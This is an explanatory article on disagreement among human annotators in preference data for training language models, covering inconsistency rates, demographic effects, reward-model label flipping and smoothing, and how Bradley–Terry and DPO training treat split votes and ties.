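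This reply is convincing within limits. A statistical model can give less weight to an unreliable label but can't determine what the annotator would have said on a better form. They also argue that inconsistency leans towards permissive ratings, whereas ordinary noise models treat errors as symmetric. That argument is weaker because it relies on the inconsistency ratio.

Their practical advice does not depend on these disputes. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. That is still few for judging an individual, since someone who repeats 70% of their answers in the long run could easily do so on only 10 of 20 items. Pooling the repeats over all annotators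 would still give a usable estimate of $R$.

### How much background explains

If disagreement comes from stable differences between annotators, those differences might follow age, politics or culture. PluriHarms suits this test because all 100 people rated all 150 prompts. Li and colleagues also recorded 10 demographic characteristics and 21 psychological measures, including moral values and empathy.

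Annotators who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower harm ratings. Those who used social media often or had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher ones. Most of the traits that Li and colleagues tested were statistically significant, but together they explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Including combinations of traits, such as politics with online experience, raised this to 6.9%. Characteristics of the prompts explained 27.3% in a separate model.

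Li and colleagues point out that annotator traits explain a small share of the total variance partly because of the study's design, since most of the variation comes from the prompts and no annotator trait could explain it. Disagreement is better measured against the variance that remains after differences between prompts are removed. But even if those differences made up half of the total, traits would account for less than 5% of the rest, or about 14% with combinations of traits. These figures may overestimate how well traits would predict new people's ratings, because the model with combinations fits 24 predictors to only 100 people.

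Annotators' backgrounds may matter more for some subjects than for others. For instance, race, sexual orientation and political affiliation all changed how strongly people reacted to prompts involving harm to children. These effects were small too, but an average over all prompts could hide them.

A larger study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, found the same mixture of real group differences and strong disagreement within groups. It recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to prompts about gender on toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

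The statistical model behind these percentages normally gives changes in odds, not in scores. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating a response above a certain level of toxicity, a man with 18% lower odds would have about a 45% chance. On the same reading, if a White participant has a 50% chance of rating a response above a certain level of emotional awareness, a Black participant would have about a 59% chance.

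Ali and colleagues also measured how much people agreed about toxicity within each group.

| Group | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Women | 0.38 |
| Men | 0.38 |
| Liberals | 0.39 |
| Conservatives | 0.33 |
| White participants | 0.35 |
| Black participants | 0.44 |

If people disagreed mainly because they belonged to different groups, members of the same group would mostly agree, and these values would be near 1. They aren't, so knowing that an annotator is a liberal or a woman leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. The rest could be noise, personal taste or both, and we can't tell which from the data because nobody repeated a rating.

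Group differences can also stay hidden when the responses being compared are too similar. Ali and colleagues cite the research behind Community Alignment, a 2025 preference dataset. That research compared 21 language models with about 15,000 people in five countries and found much less variety in the models' preferences than in the people's. If both responses in a pair express the same outlook, people who want a different one cannot show it.

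Xu and colleagues recommend recording annotators' backgrounds, which lets researchers reweight the data to match the population. This is worthwhile because a pool drawn mostly from one group would bias the majority labels toward that group's preferences, even if the effect on each pair were small. But reweighting by group won't recover most annotators' individual preferences.

### Predicting one person's answers

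A person's other answers may be more informative than their demographics. Li and colleagues report that aligning safety models to personalised judgments significantly improved predictions of people's harm ratings, although considerable room for improvement remained. The ratings came from real people, not simulated annotators, so the gain suggests that individual differences carry over from one prompt to another.

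A model can predict a person's ratings better without learning anything about their values. For example, it might learn that the person rates everything 15 points higher than average. That habit would not affect the person's choice between two responses, which depends only on which one they rate higher.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a less encouraging result for choices between responses. A language model given the person's stored memories and both responses predicted clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common choice. A model trained on other participants' choices, with features for the quality of the responses and how they used the memories, reached 72.8% on people it had not seen. Learning what people generally like about such responses improved prediction far more than providing personal information did.

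Neither model could have reached 100% accuracy, because people don't always repeat their choices. A model that knew everyone's lasting preference would still be wrong whenever someone made an error, so its expected accuracy is $1-e$, where $e$ is the error rate. With the 73.9% repeat rate for strong preferences in that study, $e$ is about 0.15 and the limit is about 85%. This estimate is rough because it rests on 46 comparisons, but it means that much of the models' apparent failure to predict individuals may come from people's own inconsistency.

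## Using models to find wrong and ambiguous labels

Asking people again is expensive, and most published datasets have only one label per pair. Many researchers therefore use reward models to check the labels. If a model gives the rejected response a higher reward than the chosen one, the label may be wrong. If it gives both responses nearly the same reward, the pair may be ambiguous.

### Ten reward models score each pair

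Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tried this on HH-RLHF. (They are a different group from the one behind the HelpSteer datasets.) They trained ten reward models on the same pairs, each time in a different random order. Every model $m$ then gave every pair $i$ a reward margin $d_{i,m}$. The researchers calculated the mean and spread of the ten margins:

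$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(d_{i,m}-\hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

The mean measures how strongly the models support the label, and the spread measures how much they differ from one another.

In one pair, the user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses, the rejected one gives an address, and the mean margin is 9.16. In another, the user wants help with an outdoor running routine. Both responses only ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind, and the mean margin is 0.0027. A third pair, about how to study for a test, has a mean margin of −5.86, which gives the recorded choice a probability of about 0.3% under the Bradley–Terry model.

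About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean, even though the models had been trained on those labels. HH-RLHF's agreement rate alone would lead us to expect about that many. If two people agree on 63% of pairs, a model that always picked the more popular response would contradict at least 24.5% of individual labels, whether those labels were mistakes or the sincere choices of a minority.

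Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label the validation pairs, which they had kept out of training. They sorted these pairs by mean margin, split them into groups of 500, and compared GPT-4's choices with the original labels in each group.

| Group of 500 validation pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the original label |
|---|---|
| Lowest margins | 16.4% |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest margins | 95.6% |

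The 16.4% covers only the 500 most extreme pairs, or 3% of the about 17,000 in the validation set, whereas a quarter of the pairs had a negative mean margin. Since agreement rises with the margin and reaches 54% near zero, GPT-4 probably supported the original label in many of the other pairs that the ensemble rejected.

### Flipping and smoothing the suspect labels

To find out how the suspect pairs affect training, Wang and colleagues sorted the training data by mean margin, divided it into ten equal slices and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest slices did worse than chance on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the remaining six were clearly better. The researchers call the lowest 20% of the data incorrect and the next 20% ambiguous.

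They then flipped the labels in the two lowest slices and trained again. Accuracy improved considerably, which they took as confirmation that the original labels were wrong. But this improvement follows almost automatically from the earlier result, because flipping every label in a slice reverses the sign of every margin in the loss, so training should produce a model with roughly the opposite ranking. If the original model gets 40% of validation pairs right, a model with exactly the opposite ranking gets 60%.

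Label smoothing is a milder correction. It replaces the target of 1 for the chosen response with $1-\alpha$, so the loss for a pair becomes

$$L_{\text{LS}} = -(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when $p$ is 0.9, a margin of about 2.2. Unlike the ordinary loss, it rises again beyond that point, which stops the model from becoming too confident. If $\alpha$ is below one half, the model still learns to favour the recorded winner. Smoothing uses the same $\alpha$ for every pair it is applied to, unlike soft labels taken from human votes.

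Smoothing reduced the harm from the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins but had almost no effect on a slice with margins near zero. It also helped with the 10% of pairs with the highest margins, where ordinary training quickly brought the loss close to zero and the model learned superficial patterns.

Using the whole dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with versions that flipped or smoothed suspect labels. They evaluated each on the original human labels, GPT-4's labels, and the pairs where the two agreed. The corrected models performed steadily on all three, but the models trained without correction scored higher on the original human labels. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to noise.

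That explanation doesn't work if the noise consists of random slips, because learning the slips in one set of pairs can't help a model predict labels on new pairs. The higher score suggests that some of the flipped or smoothed labels followed a pattern that also appears in the validation labels. The pattern could be a bias that many annotators share, such as trusting confident answers, or a real preference. It could also come from HH-RLHF's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, which can favour opposite responses to the same request.

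The corrected reward models also made reinforcement learning more stable. The language model drifted from its starting point at a steady rate, whereas with uncorrected reward models the drift accelerated and fluctuated late in training. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers to harmful prompts clearly better than those from ordinary training, and found a smaller improvement on helpful prompts. Label correction can't explain all of this gain, because a version that changed no labels and only required wider margins for strongly supported pairs also improved on harmful prompts.

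GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators 91% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (93%), which makes its use as a judge less of a problem here. But people agree on HH-RLHF pairs much less often than that, so these figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 can resolve the contested ones.

### Filtering newer datasets

Newer datasets have similar problems. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the responses in five public datasets with an existing reward model, FsfairX. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2), the rejected response scored at least as high as the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs. This was less common in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, whose builder made the rejected responses by putting bugs into working code.

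Djuhera and colleagues describe the reward model as independent, but its developers trained it partly on UltraFeedback, which also supplied some of TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues rescored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model and found a similar distribution of margins. The similarity makes the overall rate more credible, but two models can have similar distributions while rejecting different pairs.

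The researchers then removed the contradicted pairs and trained two language models, one Llama and one Qwen, with DPO. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, filtered | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
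| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

Filtering raised the average benchmark score in all ten comparisons, by between about 0.5 and 1.5 points, even though it left less data. The gains are small but too consistent to dismiss. However, the benchmarks test areas such as mathematics, code, factual knowledge and following checkable instructions, where answers can be right or wrong. A model could still score well on them if the filter had removed every label from people who like long explanations.

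Filtering by reward can also lower performance. When Djuhera and colleagues combined data from the five datasets and applied only the reward filter, the average score was 51.7 for Llama and 57.8 for Qwen, below that of unfiltered TuluDPO. Llama's score on a set of difficult mathematics problems dropped from 22.7 to 13.8. Their full recipe, which also selects well-written prompts and balances the types of task, scored 56.0 and 62.1, compared with 52.9 and 58.8 without the reward filter. The filter therefore helps when combined with other checks, but a developer can't assume that removing contradicted pairs will improve every dataset.

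### The circularity objection

A reward model trained on all annotators' labels predicts the majority preference, so a label that differs from its prediction may reflect a minority preference rather than an error.

Suppose 70% of people want short pancake recipes and 30% want long ones with explanations. A dataset contains 10,000 pairs of one short and one long recipe, each labelled by one person, and nobody makes a mistake. The reward model learns to score short recipes about 0.85 higher than long ones. The roughly 3,000 pairs in which the annotator chose the long recipe therefore get a negative margin, even though their labels are sincere.

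These labels would also fail the tests that Wang and colleagues used. A model trained only on the 3,000 suspect pairs would always choose the long recipe. It would agree with just 30% of the validation labels, worse than chance, because the validation annotators have the same tastes as the training annotators. A model trained on the same pairs with flipped labels would always choose the short recipe and agree with 70%. A judge model that favored short recipes, as most annotators do, would also disagree with the suspect labels.

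The results would be the same if everyone wanted short recipes and 30% of the labels were misclicks. A rise in validation accuracy after flipping labels therefore doesn't show whether the flipped labels were misclicks or real preferences.

If the developer flips the suspect labels and trains on all 10,000 pairs, validation accuracy stays at 70%, because the model already preferred short recipes. But the labels no longer show that almost a third of people wanted something else, and because none of them contradicts the model's preference, the margin can keep growing.

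### What human checks add

A better test is to show the suspect pairs to people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this for a collection of 40 million preference pairs. That was far too many to check in full, so human annotators verified a much smaller set under a strict protocol. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have code run to see whether it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgment themselves.

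The researchers trained one reward model, which they call the gold model, only on these verified pairs. They trained a second on labels from language models that had been given similar human-verified examples. They used the two reward models together to choose which of the remaining labels to keep and which to flip. To test these choices, they asked people to judge a random sample of the pairs, and did the same for choices made using other reward models.

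| Models making the decision | People agreed with the kept labels | People agreed with the flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Model trained on guided language-model labels | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model and guided model together | 86% | 92% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that models can correct labels. In the pancake example, new annotators would side with the flipped label only 70% of the time. The 92% rate in the last row means that few people supported the original labels, so most of these flips can't have overruled a large minority.

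In the first row, however, two older reward models made the decisions, and people rejected 40% of the flips. A developer who flips labels with whatever reward model is available could introduce two wrong labels for every three they correct.

The 92% is also weaker evidence about minority human labels than it seems. Liu and colleagues reserved the pairs that people had originally labelled for the earlier, human-guided stage and ran the automatic filter on the rest, so the labels it flipped came mostly from models and automatic methods. People's disagreement with a machine's label doesn't show that the same filter would leave a sincere minority label from a person unchanged.

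The precision of these rates is unclear because Liu and colleagues give no sample size. The annotators who verified the gold data also used written guidelines that a language model had drafted for each pair. Such guidelines can prevent careless errors, but they can also make people with different tastes give the same answer. If the people who checked the filter used them too, some of the 92% reflects shared instructions.

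In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how much the human guidance matters. They built reward models over eight rounds, adding data each time, and compared their full method with one in which a reward model and language models filtered the data without human-verified examples. The scores are averages over several reward-model benchmarks after the last round.

| Treatment of the data | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect pairs flipped and added back |
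|---|---|---|
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Training on the original data gave a score of 72.2. With human guidance, adding the flipped pairs raised the score by two to five points at every stage. Without human guidance, adding them lowered it at seven of the nine stages, counting the starting point. Flipping is riskier than removal because a wrongly flipped pair trains the model toward the opposite of what the annotator wanted, while a wrongly removed pair is only lost as training data. These results suggest that flipping is worthwhile only when the detector is very accurate.

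### Tasks where correction is safer

The case for correcting a label is strongest when the preferred response is objectively wrong. If an annotator prefers code that doesn't run, or an answer that uses the Sieve of Eratosthenes to find a generator of a group, a checker can show the error without asking how many people share the preference.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that such faults are common. The same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs. Their work improved the resulting reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had descriptions of what a good response should contain, and by 3.2 points when they used the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools. Looking things up would probably have helped much less if most suspect labels had been matters of taste.

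Language models are also better at detecting factual errors than at predicting taste. Liu and colleagues combined the judgments of all the language models they had used for labelling and compared the result with their best reward model. The combined judgments scored higher on two benchmarks of mostly objective correctness (89.6% against 87.2%, and 87.8% against 83.4%) but lower on a benchmark of people's actual preferences (75.7% against 79.8%).

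The circularity objection is strongest when annotators disagree over length, layout, tone, an underspecified request, or whether a model should help at all. Zhang and colleagues found these differences most often when they hand-coded diverging pairs. In such cases, a model's label adds little to a majority vote, and a second person who agrees with the model may simply have the same preferences.

A developer could therefore treat the two groups differently, flipping labels only when a test or a reliable source confirms the error and keeping contested labels about style. The 86% and 92% are averages over all pairs. Separate rates for objective and controversial pairs would test the objection much better, and Liu and colleagues already had language models record how objective and how controversial each pair was.

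### What a margin near zero can mean

Ambiguous pairs are harder to interpret than contradicted ones because a margin near zero has at least three possible causes. The responses may be about equally good, as in the pair about the running routine. The model may fail to detect a real difference in quality, for example because judging the responses requires specialist knowledge. Or annotators may be evenly divided, in which case the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the margin towards zero even if each of them has a firm preference.

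| Cause | Margins from ten models | Answers from several people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | All close to zero | Mostly ties |
| Undecided models | Often scattered on both sides of zero | A clear winner, if the people know the subject |
| Divided people | All close to zero, if the models have learned of the split | Firm votes for each response |

The spread of the margins can help to distinguish pairs to which all the models give small margins from pairs whose large margins cancel out. If five models give a pair a margin of 3 and five give it −3, the mean is zero even though the models disagree. In HH-RLHF, the spread was fairly low and stable for pairs in the middle of the range and rose towards both extremes, so the typical near-zero mean did not come from large margins with opposite signs. However, a low spread doesn't guarantee that the models learned enough to compare the responses.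 All ten were trained on the same data, so they could lack the same information and all give a margin near zero.

The spread can't separate pairs of equal quality from pairs that divide people, because both can produce ten margins close to zero. Standard reward models also often give one response a clear lead when people are divided. GPT-4's 54.4% agreement with the original labels on pairs with margins near zero doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because a judge that consistently favours one response in each pair would match about half the labels whether annotators chose at random or split evenly by taste.

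Discarding every pair with a small margin would also be a mistake. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only the 40% of HelpSteer3 pairs with the largest reward gaps, Llama's average score fell from 51.5 to 50.5, and Qwen's from 58.5 to 57.8. Removing only the pairs whose label contradicted the reward model raised the scores to 52.3 and 58.8. Some of the loss may come from training on less data, but the pairs with smaller gaps were evidently useful.

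To find out why a particular margin is near zero, a developer would have to show the pair to several people and let them declare a tie. That costs far more than running a reward model, but only pairs with near-zero margins would need it, and a small random sample of those would be enough to estimate how often each cause occurs.

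## What standard training does with low-agreement and tied pairs

Many developers never check which of their pairs are contested or tied, and train on all of them in the usual way. The effect depends on whether the data contain every annotator's label or only the majority's choice. The difference is easy to calculate for a single pair.

### The best margin for a split vote

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefer response A to response B, and a reward model gives A a margin of $m$ over B. If the developer trains on every label, the average loss for this pair is

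$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The first term falls as the margin grows and the second rises. The slope of the sum is $\sigma(m)-p$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the vote share:

$$\sigma(m^*) = p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If three of four annotators prefer the short necklace answer, its best margin is ln 3, or about 1.10. At a margin of zero, all four labels have equal weight, so the majority increases the margin. As the margin grows, each majority label loses weight and the dissenting label gains it. At 1.10, the three majority labels have a weight of 0.25 each, which together equals the dissenting label's 0.75, so the margin stops growing. If the vote is even, the best margin is zero.

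A majority label leaves out the dissenter, so $p$ is 1. The slope of the loss is then negative at every margin, and no finite margin is best. At a margin of 1.10, where training on all four labels would settle, the majority label still pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.25. Where training stops depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, not on how many annotators agreed.

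### The same vote under DPO

The calculation carries over to DPO, where the margin is $\beta$ times a change in log-odds. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses the corresponding loss, with a target between 0 and 1 for each pair. Chen and colleagues derive what a model would do if it fitted the vote shares perfectly:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

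With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, so a 3–1 vote multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

| Vote | Best margin | Change in the odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | × 1 |
| 55–45 | 0.20 | × 7.4 |
| 75–25 (3–1) | 1.10 | × 59,049 |
| 90–10 | 2.20 | × 3.5 billion |
| Majority label treated as certain | No finite optimum | No limit |

A 59,049-fold change in the odds can come from modest changes in the probability of each word, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If training made each of the 53 words in the short necklace answer 23% more likely and left the probability of the long answer unchanged, the odds would change by about this factor.

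Still, a soft label that makes the margin match the vote share doesn't make the model give each answer as often as people would like. If the reference model were equally likely to write either answer, the ideal DPO model would write the short one 59,049 times for every long one, although annotators preferred it by only 3 to 1. The odds would change in proportion to the vote only at $\beta = 1$.

An even vote leaves the odds between the two responses where the reference model had them, even if they were 1,000 to 1. The closer the vote, the more the result depends on the reference model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the ideal model can still favour the response that people reject, if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. With a 3–1 vote, that would take reference odds of more than 59,049 to 1, but with a 55–45 vote, 8 to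 1 is enough.

These are ideal values, and real training usually falls far short of them. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train three language models of up to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. For some pairs, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had originally given the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. By the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had reversed fewer than 10% of these rankings, although the loss had fallen steadily. It had mostly widened margins on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. They also found that the pairs DPO learns easily tend to have less ambiguous labels.

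The missing optimum can harm the model if training goes on for too long. Yang and colleagues cite Fisch and others (2024), who showed that the rewards implied by DPO drift towards infinity and often leave even the chosen responses with almost no probability. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, and a model can widen that gap by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

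### A tie stored as a win

A developer who keeps tied pairs in ordinary DPO training must store one of the two responses as the winner. For one pair, the gradient that Yang and colleagues give for the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

This expression does not depend on whether anyone preferred $y_w$, so a tie starts with the same weight as a clear preference. The bracket depends on how the two texts differ. It is zero only if every small change in the model's parameters affects both log-probabilities equally, as when the texts are identical.

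GPT-4 gave the same score to both responses in the UltraFeedback pair about Ninette de Valois, but the dataset stores one as the winner. Training on this pair makes statements such as "Confidence: 95%" more likely, because the winner contains one.

Over many pairs, these pushes can cancel. Suppose a dataset has 100 tied pairs, each with one response that states its confidence and one that doesn't, and a coin toss decides which is stored as the winner. If each kind wins 50 times, there is no net push on how often the model states its confidence. But a 55 to 45 split would be unremarkable, and at $\beta = 0.1$ its ideal effect is to multiply the odds by 7.4. With 10,000 such pairs, chance would rarely produce a split more uneven than 51 to 49, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.5.

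The cancellation fails if ties aren't broken at random. For example, a developer might always mark whichever response comes first in the file as preferred. If that response usually comes from a wordier model, training on the ties will favor longer answers.

It also fails if the model memorises the pairs. A large network can learn that the confidence statement won in the question about de Valois and lost in a question about someone else. It can then fit both labels, and both margins keep growing. A developer can limit this by making fewer passes over the data and stopping when the validation loss starts to rise.

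Even if the tie labels cancel exactly, they affect what the model learns from clear preferences. Suppose every annotator preferred the confidence statement in another 100 pairs. If the model can't distinguish these from the 100 ties, the statement wins 150 times out of 200. Training then settles on a margin of 1.10 for all 200 pairs, which is too small for the clear pairs and too large for the ties.

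### Reward models on agreed, tied and diverging pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can tell such pairs apart. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority labels or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref, they also tested two larger reward models from other developers, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion).

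For Bradley–Terry models, they measured the probability that the model gave to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 0.5. For the others, they measured the gap in reward between the two responses. The last column of the table gives the area under the ROC curve when a small gap is used to identify diverging pairs. This is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair without such a conflict, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

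| Reward model | Trained on | Tested on | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties | Detection of diverging pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | Majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | All labels | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.438 |
| Skywork, 27B | Its developers' data | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.494 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | Majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.482 |
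| Bradley–Terry, 8B | All labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.489 |
| Score regression, 8B | Combined scores | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 (gap) | 0.86 (gap) | 0.488 |
| Score regression, 8B | All scores | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 (gap) | 0.34 (gap) | 0.481 |
| Nemotron, 70B | Its developers' data | MultiPref | 7.33 (gap) | 3.48 (gap) | 0.400 |

All eight models favoured one response less strongly when annotators agreed on a tie, so they had learned something about near-indifference. But Zhang and colleagues report that, even after training on all labels, the models favoured one response in diverging pairs about as strongly as in pairs where annotators agreed on which response was better.

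The regression model trained on combined scores gave slightly different results, with an average gap of 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on those with significant preferences in both directions. Both values lie between its average gaps for agreed ties and agreed preferences, which may explain why detection came out at or slightly below chance. If the comparison pairs included agreed ties, selecting pairs with small gaps would pick out the ties before the diverging pairs. Most of the detection values are also too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing with 500 test pairs.

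In theory, training on all labels should have helped, since the best margin for each pair then depends on its vote share. On MultiPref, it mostly made the model less confident about everything, with average confidence falling from 0.79 to 0.67 for agreed preferences and from 0.66 to 0.58 for agreed ties. The model had to judge new pairs from their text alone, and it evidently hadn't learned which texts divide people. Accuracy in predicting individual labels fell slightly, from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2.

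Using every label can also give some pairs too much influence, because the number of annotators per pair in HelpSteer2 varies from three to five. When Gopalan and colleagues simulated their three-response example, DPO raised the probability of the best response from 33% to 48% when every pair had the same number of labels, but lowered it to 21% when the numbers were very unequal.

A strong prediction on a diverging pair can be right. A pair with a 3–1 vote can count as diverging, and the correct probability for it is 0.75, close to the 0.79 that the majority-label model gave agreed preferences. A strong prediction is clearly wrong for a 2–2 vote, where the correct margin is zero, but a margin of zero would not distinguish the split vote from a tie. Zhang and colleagues' distributional reward models, which predict a spread of rewards, detected diverging pairs better than chance, so the texts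 contain some clues about whether annotators will disagree.

More recent reward models handle one kind of tie fairly well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The leading models scored between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100. Larger models seem to do better. Of two reward models that the researchers trained, the one with 8 billion parameters scored 76.4 and the one with 70 billion scored 88.3.

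However, a model can pass this test and still arbitrarily score one correct answer above another. If it gives "red" 5 points, "green" 4 and every wrong answer 0, the correct answers differ by only 1 point, and both score at least 4 points above the wrong ones. At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of "red" over "green" by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The test also covers only equally correct answers and has no pairs on which people firmly disagree.

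### Judge models name winners too

Developers often use a language model as a judge to label pairs and to compare finished models. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the standard prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chatbots this way, and counted how often the judge picked a winner rather than a tie.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
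| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All diverging pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging pairs with strong disagreement | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when annotators diverged as when they agreed. The HelpSteer2 result is less clear. Across all diverging pairs, the judge picked a winner at a rate about halfway between its rates for agreed ties and agreed preferences. But where annotators disagreed strongly, it again picked a winner as often as on agreed pairs.

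The judge also tended to take the same side. Zhang and colleagues looked at diverging MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When one response complied and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%, and the rest were ties. When both responses refused, the judge usually preferred the one that suggested a solution (74% wins) or encouraged the user to seek professional help (77%). A response that plainly stated it couldn't comply won only 22% of the time.

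These rates describe only the judge's choices. If most annotators of those pairs also preferred the complying response, the judge's choices matched the majority's, which may or may not be what a developer wants. Such a judge would give low scores to a model that refuses whenever a substantial minority objects, even if the developer had chosen that policy.

Underspecified prompts produce a similar problem. On a separate set of these prompts, the judge's scores averaged 8.48 out of 10 for responses that covered several possible meanings and 6.94 for responses that asked the user what they meant. Covering several meanings takes more text, and a user who knows what they want might prefer a short question.

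Zhang and colleagues then looked for these cases in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by a judge model. They used one of their distributional reward models to rank the prompts by how divisive five leading language models' responses were, and read the top 50, about 5% of the benchmark. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of these, one model asked for clarification, and its response lost in five of them.

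The 21 cases are enough to establish a strong tendency, at least among the most divisive prompts. The six cases with clarifying questions are too few for a reliable rate, since five losses out of six would be unsurprising even if such questions generally lost only half the time. Together, the 27 cases make up less than 3% of the benchmark, so they would shift a model's overall score only slightly. The effect could be much larger if a developer used the same kind of judge to label training pairs, because whichever response the judge favored would then be labeled as the chosen one in every similar dispute.

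### Majority and minority margins under DPO

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, directly tested how DPO treats minority preferences. They had GPT-3.5 turn survey questions on global issues and their possible answers into short dialogues, and built preference pairs for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. In each pair, the chosen response expressed an opinion sampled in proportion to its share of that country's survey results, and the rejected response expressed a different opinion picked at random.

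The experiment trained two small language models, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, and tracked the reward margins on held-out pairs. The margin rose during training when the chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but it was negative and kept falling when the chosen response expressed the least common one.

Yao and colleagues describe this as DPO having difficulty optimising minority preferences, but it is also the result that minimises the loss. Suppose 60% of a country holds one opinion and 10% holds another. In pairs of these two opinions, the first wins six times for each time it loses, so the margin that minimises the loss is ln 6, or about 1.8. The minority's margin is then −1.8, because it is the same pair in reverse order. A single model with no information about who is asking can't have a positive margin in both directions, however well it is trained.

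The researchers' more serious finding was that the range of opinions in the models' answers moved further from the range in the survey as DPO training went on. The formula for the ideal DPO model may explain why. The researchers had fine-tuned each model on example responses before DPO. If a fine-tuned model already favors one opinion over another by about 6 to 1, as people do, then DPO on a 6–1 vote multiplies those odds by 6 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 60 million at $\beta = 0.1$. The minority opinion would nearly disappear from the answers, although one in seven of the people who hold either opinion supports it.

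By design, every pair in the experiment set one opinion against another. The proportions of the opinions were known, and the labels contained no errors. Ordinary preference data mix such conflicts with errors, ties and pairs that nearly everyone judges the same way, so the effect on a general chatbot could be much weaker.

### From these tests to deployed chatbots

Tests on larger models have mostly examined the reward model's scores, not the answers a language model gives after training on them. Zhang and colleagues included reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, and the largest was the worst at detecting diverging pairs. But they didn't train a language model with any of these reward models. Their warning that users with less common preferences will get worse answers is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, since reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce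 answers the reward model scores highly.

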